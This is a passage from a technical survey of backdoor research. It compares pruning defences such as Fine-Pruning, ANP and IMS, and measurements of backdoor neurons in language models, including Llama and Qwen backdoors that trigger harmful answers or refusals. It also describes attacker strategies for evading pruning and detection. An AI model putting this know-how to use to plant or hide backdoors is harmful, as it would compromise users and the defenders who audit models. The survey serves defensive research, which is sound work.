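In five of the six cases, removing less than half a percent of the neurons nearly ended the backdoor with little loss of general knowledge. Scores on a mathematics test never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. The share of neurons removed is similar to the 0.1% altered by DeCNIP, a pruning defence for language models. Performance sometimes fell more on the kind of prompt used in fine-tuning. For the harmful-answer backdoor in Qwen 3, a score for how closely answers to clean prompts matched reference answers fell from 92.9% to 82.5%.

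These results support concentration and, for the most part, separability. They don't support identifiability, because Yu and colleagues used triggered prompts to train the switches. They also searched for the smallest removal that worked, so they could have found one of many possible sets of neurons. A small removal can also damage the model. A cruder method of training the switches removed only 0.10% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 and reduced the attack success rate to zero, but it also reduced the mathematics score to zero and the MMLU score to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

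Yu and colleagues also searched for a set of neurons that could produce the refusal backdoor with the rest of the model switched off. As in the chain of ten neurons, running the backdoor took more neurons than breaking it. In Llama 3.1, this set contained 1.7% of neurons, compared with 0.42% for the set whose removal stopped the backdoor. In Qwen 3, the figures were 6.8% and 0.18%.

They conclude that the backdoor occupies a compact part of the model, separate from its normal abilities, because the overlap between the neurons that can run the backdoor on their own and the cleaned model is only 1.70% of Llama 3.1. But those neurons make up only 1.7% of the model in total, so the cleaned model still contains almost all of them. Removing a mostly different set of neurons stopped the backdoor, possibly by cutting a connection it needs.

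### Backdoors planted during pretraining

The backdoors in *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek* came from brief fine-tuning with LoRA on about 100 poisoned examples, each repeated many times. An attacker could also poison pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model on huge amounts of text. Researchers can study this in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

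Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most to the choice of language in ordinary text. They measured importance causally, by copying a head's output from one run of the model into another and checking how much the prediction changed. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the two lists shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. The backdoor was partly using heads that the models already used to choose a language.

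The shared heads make the backdoor harder to separate from ordinary ability. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled them, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. But disabling the heads for French had no significant effect in the two larger models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default language for the models.

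Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. The backdoor was spread out in the early layers, where many heads combined the trigger words into a single signal. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. The backdoor was concentrated in the last of the 32 layers, where the MLP turned the signal into French and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

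The signal also passed through a single position in the text, the last token of the trigger (a token is a word or part of a word). When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the model's internal state at that position, in any layer, the backdoor almost completely stopped working. But the model applies the same weights at every position, so this position has no weights of its own for a defender to prune. Corrupting the state there could also make the output incoherent, although they did not measure the damage systematically.

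In the middle layers, simple classifiers that could recognise French from the model's internal state labelled the signal as English, even though the backdoor needed that signal. A search for signs of the attacker's intended output would have missed it there.

The opposite error is also possible, as *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found in the two smaller Gaperon models. The study used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but most of those in the attention and MLP outputs had little control over the language switch. The features that controlled it were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

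In the residual stream at layer 15 of the larger model, two types of autoencoder both found features that identified the French trigger without error. Removing the selected features from one type reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French by 79 percentage points, while removing those from the other type reduced it by only 6 points. Even the successful removal did not identify a few weights to prune, because each feature is a pattern of activity across many dimensions of the model's internal state, and many weights can contribute to it.

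## Pruning experiments on classifiers trained by one party

In the language-model measurements, the smallest removals of weights relied on knowing the trigger, which a real defender does not. Researchers have tested pruning without the trigger mostly on classifiers trained by a single party, such as a company that sells training as a service or a stranger who posted a model online. This setting has no honest clients to dilute the poison, and the attacker may have controlled the whole training process.

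### Fine-Pruning

Liu and colleagues designed Fine-Pruning for a customer who outsources training, gets back a network that may contain a backdoor, and has some clean examples that the trainer never saw. They tested it on the face network with the sunglasses trigger, the speech network with the noise trigger, and a traffic-sign detector that put a sign in a wrong category when the sign had a Post-it note on it. The attacker succeeded if the detector chose any wrong category, which makes this backdoor harder to defend against than one with a fixed target.

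The face recognition attack put the sunglasses on images of 180 of the 1,283 people. The speech attack added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones, and the traffic sign attack added a poisoned copy of every training image. Accuracy on clean inputs was 97.8% for faces, 99% for speech and 85% for traffic signs.

The defence has four steps:

1. Run clean examples through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
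2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, measure clean accuracy, and repeat with the next lowest.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean examples.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing neurons there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

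Pruning had roughly three phases. At first nothing changed, because the removed neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held steady, because pruning had reached neurons that only the trigger activated. Finally, clean accuracy began to fall, which is the defender's signal to stop pruning.

The second phase came late, and the backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. In the speech network, whose last convolutional layer has 256 neurons, that range would be 174 to 210 neurons. These counts overstate the size of the backdoor, because the neurons removed in the first phase did nothing for either task. A defender who knew which neurons carried the backdoor could have removed far fewer. The threshold is high mainly because dormancy is a poor way to tell backdoor neurons from idle ones.

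A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure when the backdoor stops working, and has only clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. Liu and colleagues stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then, pruning alone had cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition. This worked because the backdoors failed before the original task did. That order isn't guaranteed, and when Chen and colleagues pruned the smallest weights of poisoned networks, the original task failed first.

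### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows that the defender will prune. If the attacker controls training, he can make clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of neurons and leave the rest of the layer dormant. A defender who prunes the most dormant neurons first then removes only neurons that neither kind of input activates.

In the face network, about 84% of the layer's neurons stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, as did about 97% in the traffic sign network and 85% in the speech network. Pruning had no effect on the face backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. The traffic sign backdoor kept working as clean accuracy fell. Compared with the ordinary backdoor,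 the attack's success rate without any defence dropped from 99% to 90% for traffic signs and hardly changed for the other two networks.

These backdoors are concentrated in at most about a sixth of the layer, but they can't be separated from the task, which depends on the same neurons. The attack requires control over training, because someone who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset can't choose which neurons will learn them. The experiment therefore shows that a network can combine the two behaviours in the same neurons, but not that ordinary data poisoning usually has this result.

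Liu and colleagues counter this attack with fine-tuning. If clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons, training on clean examples also adjusts the weights that the backdoor relies on. An ordinary backdoor should resist fine-tuning better, because if a neuron is inactive on every clean example, its weights don't affect the error and training doesn't change them. The table shows the attack success rates they measured.

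| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combination never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. It raised clean accuracy in the traffic sign network, from 84.9% to 87.3% for the ordinary backdoor.

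Only the traffic sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though that backdoor used neurons that looked dormant on clean inputs. In the speech network, fine-tuning worked slightly worse against the pruning-aware backdoor than against the ordinary one, when it should have worked better. Perhaps some of the "dormant" neurons were active on a few clean examples, which would have let fine-tuning change them, but the averages Liu and colleagues recorded don't show whether this happened.

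Adding pruning to fine-tuning made no difference for faces, and a difference of only about five percentage points against the pruning-aware traffic sign backdoor. It made a large difference in the other three cases. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone works as well as the combination against a pruning-aware attacker, but in their speech results the backdoor succeeded 52.0% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% after the combination.

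They also argue for pruning by modeling attacker and defender as players in a game, where the defender's score is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate. For speech, fine-tuning alone scores 0.555 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one. Pruning followed by fine-tuning scores 0.968 and 0.986, so it is better for the defender against either attack. An attacker who knew that the defender would only fine-tune could hide the backdoor in dormant neurons. Pruning removes those neurons, which forces the attacker to put the backdoor in neurons that fine-tuning can change.

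Liu and colleagues do not claim that this always works. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and the attacker might find weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. Adding enough random noise to the weights first would erase any backdoor, but in the limit that means retraining the network from scratch. Fine-tuning their networks took minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

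### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

A defender who could recognise backdoor neurons more reliably would not have to remove most of a layer. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) proposed that sensitivity is a better sign of a backdoor neuron than dormancy. They noticed that small changes to a backdoored network can activate the backdoor even when no image contains the trigger.

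To show this, they multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + *δ* and its bias by 1 + *ξ*. They chose a separate *δ* and *ξ* for every neuron, between −*ε* and *ε*, to cause as much error as possible on clean images. At the same *ε*, backdoored networks misclassified more images than clean networks did, mostly as the attacker's label.

Wu and Wang tested whether the imbalance in the training data caused this fragility. In one attack, poisoning had enlarged the attacker's target class from 5,000 images to 7,250 and reduced every other class to 4,750. They trained a clean network on data with the same imbalance. It was about as robust as an ordinary clean network, so the fragility came from the backdoor.

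They suggest that the changes switch on dormant backdoor neurons. Suppose that on a clean image, the weighted inputs of such a neuron add up to 1 and its constant is −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. If *ε* is 0.4, the changes can raise the weighted sum to 1.4 and the constant to −0.72. The total becomes 0.68, and the neuron fires without the trigger.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP, looks for neurons whose removal would protect the network from such changes. Each neuron gets a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. Let *L*(*u*, *v*) be the network's error on clean data when its weights are multiplied by *u* and its constants by *v*. ANP then solves

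min over *m* of { *α* × *L*(*m*, 1) + (1 − *α*) × max over *δ*, *ξ* of *L*(*m* + *δ*, 1 + *ξ*) }.

The first term is the ordinary error of the masked network. The second is its error under the most damaging changes within the limit, and *α* sets their balance. Wu and Wang set *α* to 0.2. The program alternates between finding a damaging change and adjusting the masks to withstand it. After 2,000 rounds, it removes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged.

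In the example, with a mask value of 0, the inputs can contribute at most 0.4 × 1. The total is then at most 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32, so no allowed change can make the neuron fire. Removing the neuron therefore lowers the second term. If clean images also needed the neuron, removing it would raise the first term, which makes the program less likely to prune neurons that the task depends on.

This approach needs little data because there are few masks to learn. The network that Wu and Wang used most, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. They gave the defender 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and tested six attacks that had success rates between 92.9% and 100% before pruning. ANP reduced the success rate to below 1% for five of the attacks and to 4.0% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average.

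Fine-Pruning did much worse with the same images. The Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, still succeeded 65.4% of the time, and two attacks that use a different trigger for each image succeeded 20.7% and 32.4% of the time. Plain fine-tuning with large steps reduced attack success almost as much as ANP, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7 points. When Wu and Wang cut the defender's data to 50 images, ANP still kept each attack's average success rate below 6%, but clean accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points.

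ANP also provides some of the best evidence from classifiers that a backdoor can depend on a small part of a network. Removing 233 of the 4,810 neurons (4.8%) reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 100% to 0.46%. ANP found these neurons using only clean images, unlike the language-model searches that used triggered prompts.

The share of neurons removed varied with the network, though. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, ANP removed 8 of 560 neurons, or 1.4%. In a digit network made only of fully connected layers, where every neuron receives the whole output of the previous layer, it removed 560 of 2,000, or 28%. Clean accuracy in that network fell from 98.1% to 93.9%, and the backdoor still worked 1.9% of the time. Both backdoors came from poisoned digit images, so the share measured in one type of network gives little information about the share in another.

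The choice of layer also made a large difference. In the convolutional digit network, removing two neurons from the second convolutional layer cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0.43%. When Wu and Wang allowed pruning only in the fully connected layer, ANP removed 150 neurons and clean accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, but the backdoor still worked 4.4% of the time. They suspect that the neurons most closely tied to simple triggers are usually in early layers. If so, a defence that always prunes the last convolutional layer may leave them in place.

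A more thorough search can make ANP less effective. When Wu and Wang used ten steps instead of one to find each damaging change, with *ε* still at 0.4, ANP removed 296 neurons instead of 233, but the Blended attack still worked 31.3% of the time. So many neurons had become sensitive that ANP could no longer separate the backdoor neurons from the others. Wu and Wang still found that ANP worked over a wide range of settings, and suggested that defenders choose the settings by testing them on a known attack.

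### Masks that work in both directions

A defender without the trigger can also test a proposed division of the network by using both a mask and its inverse. If the mask removes the backdoor and preserves performance on the task, the inverse mask, which removes what the first one keeps, should leave a network that responds to the trigger but does badly at the task. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* uses this idea in a defence called invertible masking using selection (IMS).

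An exact inverse would not work, because the two behaviours need many of the same filters, and dividing every layer between them would break both networks. IMS therefore learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each filter. The first, *a*, assigns the filter to the task or to the backdoor. The second, *s*, determines whether both networks share it. Leaving out a function that pushes *a* towards 0 or 1, the formulas are

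mask = *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*)

inverse mask = (1 − *a*) + *s* × *a*.

| *a* | *s* | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | keeps it | removes it | task |
| 0 | 0 | removes it | keeps it | backdoor |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | keeps it | keeps it | shared |

The repaired network is the one with the ordinary mask, so it loses only the filters assigned to the backdoor. IMS keeps the filters that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task, which avoids unnecessary damage, but a backdoor that ran entirely through shared filters would survive.

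IMS learns these numbers without the trigger by creating substitutes for it. It first fits the masks to clean images, so that the masked network agrees with the original and the inverse network doesn't. It measures agreement by multiplying the probabilities that two networks give to each class and adding the products. If both networks give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the sum is 0.82, but it falls to 0.18 if one of them reverses the two figures. Training minimises −ln(sum) where the networks should agree and −ln(1 − sum) where they should disagree.

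IMS then alternates between two problems. In the inner problem, it searches for a change to each clean image that makes the original network give a different answer and the inverse network give that same answer. Because the inverse network lacks filters that matter to the task, a change that works on both networks is more likely to exploit the backdoor. In the outer problem, IMS adjusts the masks until the masked network gives the original answer despite the change.

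The changed images tended to resemble triggered ones. In most tests, the original network put more of them into the attacker's class than expected by chance, and IMS removed the backdoor more completely when this share was higher. The success of IMS therefore depends partly on whether its search finds the backdoor. Defenders cannot check this because they don't know which class the attacker chose.

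The experiments covered eight attacks, four network designs, three image datasets and three poisoning rates, giving 288 backdoored models. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. Besides attack success and clean accuracy, the researchers measured recovery, which is whether the repaired network gives triggered images their correct labels again. A defence can stop the network from giving the attacker's label but still leave it giving another wrong one.

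The table compares IMS with Fine-Pruning, ANP and two fine-tuning defences, FT-SAM and SAU. FT-SAM trains the network to stay accurate when its weights are perturbed. SAU creates misleading images and trains the network to stop misclassifying them. The figures are medians on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

| Clean images per class | Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost | Shortfall in recovery |
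|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fine-Pruning | 29.5 | 3.2 | 66.5 |
| 2 | ANP | 51.4 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| 2 | IMS | 5.6 | 17.3 | 38.9 |
| 2 | FT-SAM | 4.6 | 19.0 | 55.3 |
| 2 | SAU | 1.9 | 23.5 | 57.7 |
| 10 | Fine-Pruning | 6.0 | 6.2 | 56.1 |
| 10 | ANP | 25.2 | 0.0 | 58.5 |
| 10 | IMS | 4.7 | 9.8 | 28.5 |
| 10 | FT-SAM | 4.8 | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| 10 | SAU | 2.0 | 11.6 | 42.1 |
| 100 | Fine-Pruning | 12.4 | 0.4 | 36.7 |
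| 100 | ANP | 16.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 |
| 100 | IMS | 4.2 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| 100 | FT-SAM | 3.3 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| 100 | SAU | 2.3 | 4.5 | 37.1 |

IMS stopped more attacks than the older pruning defences, especially when data were scarce. With two images per class, the median loss of clean accuracy was 17.3 for IMS, 3.2 for Fine-Pruning and zero for ANP, though the paper calls the extra loss marginal. The size of the loss suggests that IMS often removed filters the task needed.

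Pruning competes best with fine-tuning when the defender has too few images to retrain the network safely, though even then it damages performance on the original task. With two images per class, the pruning method IMS restored far more correct labels than FT-SAM or SAU and lost slightly less accuracy. With ten, IMS still restored more correct labels, but FT-SAM lost much less accuracy and stopped attacks about equally well. With 100, FT-SAM was better on all three measures.

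The researchers also tried IMS on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, removing dimensions of the model's internal representation instead of filters. After pruning, two of the three attacks had median success rates below 7%, and the model lost little clean accuracy. The third attack, which creates a different trigger for each image, still succeeded 67% to 73% of the time, and giving the defender more clean images did not help. Its backdoor may not have been confined to particular dimensions, or IMS may have removed the wrong ones.

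### Tests by other researchers

The designers of a defence usually choose the attacks and settings for its first test, so comparisons by others are valuable. For example, in Wu and Wang's tests of ANP, no attack kept a success rate above 4% when the defender had 500 images. In the IMS experiments, the median success rate after ANP was 16.7%, even though the defender had 100 images per class, or 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The IMS experiments covered more datasets and network designs, but they came from a paper promoting a rival method.

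In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, including Fine-Pruning and ANP. Their full comparison used four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. On their main network with 5% of the data poisoned, most defences weakened the backdoors without a large loss of clean accuracy. The Blended attack remained difficult for most defences on all four datasets. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler datasets.

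BackdoorBench contradicts the claim that ANP is easy to set up. When Wu and colleagues varied the pruning settings of ANP and two other pruning defences, attack success and clean accuracy both changed greatly. A defender guided only by clean accuracy could choose a setting that looks safe but leaves the backdoor intact, or prune more than necessary to be sure of removing it.

Heavier poisoning may make a backdoor easier to remove. In the benchmark, ANP did fairly well at all poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, apart from a few attacks. In one attack whose trigger was a faint wave pattern, ANP pruned 328 neurons when 5% of the data were poisoned and 466 when 10% were. Triggered images still formed a distinct group inside the repaired network at the 5% rate, but not at 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning produces a more pronounced backdoor whose neurons are easier to identify.

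Attack success after Fine-Pruning first rose with the amount of poison and then fell sharply, so the defence was weakest at intermediate poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues examined the same pattern in plain fine-tuning. A network trained with 5% poison already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed it. With 10% poison, the figure was 92%, which left more errors to correct and led to larger changes. On this account, the poisoning rate affected the result by changing how well the network had learned its ordinary task, which has little to do with the size of the backdoor.

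A third defence, which uses no data, prunes the filters that could most amplify a change in their input. It showed the opposite trend, in that it usually worked less well against attacks as the poisoning rate rose. Wu and colleagues propose that more neurons take part in the backdoor at higher rates, which makes it harder to remove them all without harming the task. Heavier poisoning may therefore make a backdoor easier to notice but also involve more neurons.

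In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that poisoning more images made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They developed a repair method that fine-tunes the network to make its internal representations as different as possible from the original's, while keeping it accurate on trusted images. With 1% of the training data as trusted images, the method repaired every CIFAR-10 model they tested and lost at most 2% of clean accuracy. It outperformed the other repair methods in their comparison, including Fine-Pruning.

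They also studied an attacker who can edit the weights and places the backdoor in only a small subset of them. That backdoor was harder to remove than those from data poisoning, and also hard to detect. This is nearly the opposite of what the survey's assumption implies, since the backdoor was small by design. Like the hand-edited backdoors of Qi and colleagues, it did not come from poisoned data, but it shows that a small backdoor can be hard to remove.

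*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 defences in 122,236 experiments and found that most of the newer ones did not improve substantially on two early ones. The same team later developed IMS, and reported in the IMS paper that newer pruning methods had rarely beaten Fine-Pruning consistently, even though Fine-Pruning relies on a crude sign, dormancy, to choose what to prune.

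Dunnett and colleagues also question whether filters divide into clean and backdoor ones. They re-examined the evidence for the defence that ranks filters by amplification. Its designers had measured how much each filter's output changed when the trigger appeared. Most filters reacted at least slightly, and the filters did not form two separate groups. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that pruning may not be the best approach. A filter can react without being part of the backdoor, but if filters differ only by degree, any cut-off will either keep some that help the backdoor or remove some that help the task.

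They make a similar objection to the method based on pre-activations. Its designers showed the telltale pattern for one filter but did not publish the distribution of scores across all layers, so it is unclear how well the score separates the two groups.

The wider literature has other problems. *SoK*, a 2025 review subtitled *The Last Line of Defense* (not the 2023 comparison of triggers with the same short title), examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 73% relied on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and the main ANP experiments used both. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. This omission matters especially for pruning, because Liu and colleagues defeated pruning on its own with such an attacker in 2018.

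The review also reports more than 3,000 experiments of its own. These did not include Fine-Pruning, ANP or IMS, although Fine-Pruning is among the defences that researchers most often use for comparison. The experiments still give reasons for caution about results on small datasets. Two fine-tuning defences that had done well on digits severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. In ten repeated runs of the same attack on another dataset, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single low rate after pruning could be partly luck.

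*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) gives the most direct evidence on whether poisoned classifiers contain recognisable backdoor neurons. It examined 12 common attacks and 17 defences. Many of the attacks hide the trigger in the image or make the network represent triggered and clean images in similar ways, but they still left prominent backdoor-related neurons, and defences that inspect the model's parameters could weaken them. This supports the survey's assumption for the attacks researchers usually test. However, the paper also introduces Grond, an attack that limits how much the backdoor changes the parameters and so leaves less for such defences to find. The prominent neurons may therefore be common partly because earlier attackers did not try to avoid them.

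## Pruning experiments on a global model trained by many clients

Fine-Pruning, ANP and IMS all need trusted clean images, which a federated server may not have. Wu and colleagues proposed a method for servers without such images in 2020 and revised it for a conference in 2022. The 2022 survey cites this method in support of its assumption. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes it as the first defence against federated backdoors to work on the global model after the server has combined the clients' updates.

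### Ranking and voting

The server first sends the trained global model to the clients. Each client runs its own training images through the model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. For a filter, the activation is the sum of its outputs over all positions in the image. The clients send the server only a ranking or a list of votes, because the averages themselves could reveal something about the private images and an attacker could report absurdly large values.

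With ranking, each client numbers the neurons from least to most active. The server averages each neuron's positions and prunes the neurons with the lowest averages first. With voting, the server announces a pruning rate, such as 40%, and each client votes to drop that share of the neurons, starting with the least active. The server then prunes the neurons with the most votes to drop. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well for Wu and colleagues, but a server that doesn't know a good rate may need extra rounds of communication to find one.

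Suppose a layer has five neurons and the server will remove two. Neuron E carries the backdoor and is almost inactive on clean images. The table shows how three honest clients and one dishonest client rank the neurons, where 1 is the least active. If the clients vote, each one votes to remove the neurons it ranks 1 and 2.

| Neuron | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Dishonest client | Average rank | Votes to keep |
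|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| E (backdoor) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Neurons C and D have the lowest average ranks, so ranking removes them and leaves the backdoor neuron, E. Voting removes C and E because they have the fewest votes to keep. The dishonest client's rank of 5 for E raises its average much more than an honest 3 would, but in a vote either rank counts as one vote to keep. Without the dishonest client, both methods would remove C and E.

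One dishonest ranking has less effect when there are more clients. With ten clients and 50 neurons, as in most of the experiments on handwritten digits, an attacker who moves a neuron from the bottom of its ranking to the top raises that neuron's average rank by only 4.9 places (49/10). The server usually removed more than 30 neurons, so this would rarely prevent the removal of a neuron that the honest clients had ranked near the bottom.

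The server prunes one neuron at a time and checks clean accuracy on a small validation set. It stops when removing the next neuron would lower clean accuracy by more than about one percentage point. A server without validation images can send the pruning order back to the clients and ask them to report their accuracy at different pruning rates, though this gives attackers another chance to send false reports.

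### Fine-tuning and extreme weights

After pruning, the server can ask the clients to fine-tune the smaller network, which usually takes about ten rounds. The server still doesn't know which clients are attackers, so the attackers take part too.

The last step removes the unusually large weights that a backdoor should need under the majority argument. The server calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of all the weights in the last convolutional layer. It keeps a weight *w* only if

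*μ* − *Δ* × *σ* ≤ *w* ≤ *μ* + *Δ* × *σ*

and sets every other weight to zero. If the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and *Δ* is 3, weights between −0.15 and 0.15 survive. The server starts with a large *Δ* and lowers it until clean accuracy begins to suffer. This is a kind of clipping, but it deletes extreme weights instead of shrinking them to the limit, and it acts on the finished model, not on the clients' contributions. Wu and colleagues also normalise the input images, so that an attacker can't win with extreme pixel values.

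### What pruning alone achieved

Most experiments had ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Each client held images from only three of the ten classes. Wu and colleagues chose this split because it was the hardest to defend. Compared with seven classes per client, training needed more rounds and the attack needed fewer. The attacker amplified its updates so that they would still affect the model after averaging. Each backdoor made the model mistake one chosen class for another, such as a 9 for a 4.

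The MNIST experiments covered 18 backdoors. Nine made the model classify a 9 as one of the other digits, and nine did the reverse. Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less for five backdoors with ranking and for seven with voting. In all other cases, the rate was still at least 97.6%.

The server removed 30 to 40 of the layer's 50 neurons, and clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average. In the two cases that Wu and colleagues plotted, the server could remove more than 30 neurons before performance on either the original task or the backdoor declined. The original task therefore did not need most of this layer, contrary to what the survey's assumption would suggest. The surviving backdoors also worked with the remaining 10 to 20 neurons. This is consistent with a small backdoor, but it shows only how many neurons the backdoor needed, not how many the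 poisoning had changed.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to neurons that served both the backdoor and the ordinary task. They infer this from whether the backdoor or clean accuracy declined first during pruning. When the attacker wanted a 9 to be classified as a 2, the backdoor failed before clean accuracy dropped, so the server could remove it. When the target was 0, clean accuracy dropped first and the server had to stop pruning.

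For two of the backdoors, the reported figures suggest a different explanation, a failure of identifiability. These backdoors were separable from the task, but ranking picked the wrong neurons. When the attacker turned a 1 into a 9, ranking and voting each removed 38 neurons from the same trained model. Ranking left the attack success rate at 99.9%, with clean accuracy at 95.9%, while voting reduced the success rate to 0.3%, with clean accuracy at 96.4%. When the attacker turned a 9 into a 4, ranking removed 34 neurons and the attack still worked every time, while voting removed 35 and cut the success rate to 0.5%. The other 11 backdoors survived both methods, and they may have shared neurons with the task or just have been hard to find.

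The 2020 version of the paper says that pruning's success depends heavily on which digit the attacker targets, and gives the change from 9 to 1 as an easy case. Another of its experiments makes this doubtful. Wu and colleagues planted that backdoor with triggers of one, three, five, seven and nine pixels. Pruning removed only the nine-pixel backdoor, and the other four still worked at least 96.9% of the time. Evidently, the shape of the trigger or chance differences between training runs can matter as much as the choice of digit.

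### Adding the other steps

The full method did much better. The table gives averages over 18 backdoors on MNIST and nine on each of the other datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 experiments used four attackers instead of one, and each put a different piece of the trigger into its training images. The test images contained the whole trigger.

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | Pruning, then removing extreme weights | The same, with fine-tuning in between |
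|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Attack success | 99.7% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| MNIST | Clean accuracy | 98.3% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Attack success | 99.7% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 87.6% | 13.0% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 72.4% | 71.1% | 71.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST, pruning accounted for most of the drop in the average attack success rate, which fell to 23.6%, and for 5.3 of the 5.6 percentage points of lost accuracy. Pruning barely weakened two backdoors, which still succeeded 93.6% and 87.7% of the time, but removing extreme weights then reduced those rates to 0.2% and 3.2%. On CIFAR-10, the average was still 46.6% after pruning, so removing extreme weights mattered more. The 2020 and 2022 versions of the paper report the same CIFAR-10 results but describe different networks, one with four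 convolutional layers and the other using the standard VGG11 design, so it isn't clear what size of network these figures apply to.

Wu and colleagues also removed extreme weights without pruning first. They used two networks for MNIST, one with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers and one with 20 and 50. In the small network, the average attack success rate fell from over 99% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.2%. In the larger one, the average fell only to 42.5%, and rates for individual backdoors ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%. In the 2020 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues had reported that removing extreme weights did not work at all on the larger network.

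The small network provides some of the best support for the survey's wording, because the server removed a small portion of the weights, 30 on average. If the filters covered at least 3 by 3 pixels, the layer had at least 16 × 8 × 9 = 1,152 weights, so this was no more than 2.6% of them. In the larger network, the server deleted 137 weights on average, at most 1.5% of the layer under the same assumption, and many backdoors survived, probably by using redundant neurons.

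Pruning reduced the larger network's last convolutional layer to between 10 and 20 neurons, about the size of the same layer in the small network. This may be why the two steps work better together.

The choice of *Δ* also affects the result. In the test with five trigger sizes, Wu and colleagues fixed it at 3, and the backdoors with three and seven pixels still worked 34.8% and 32.9% of the time. They say a better-chosen limit would have reduced these figures further.

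### Fine-tuning with attackers in the room

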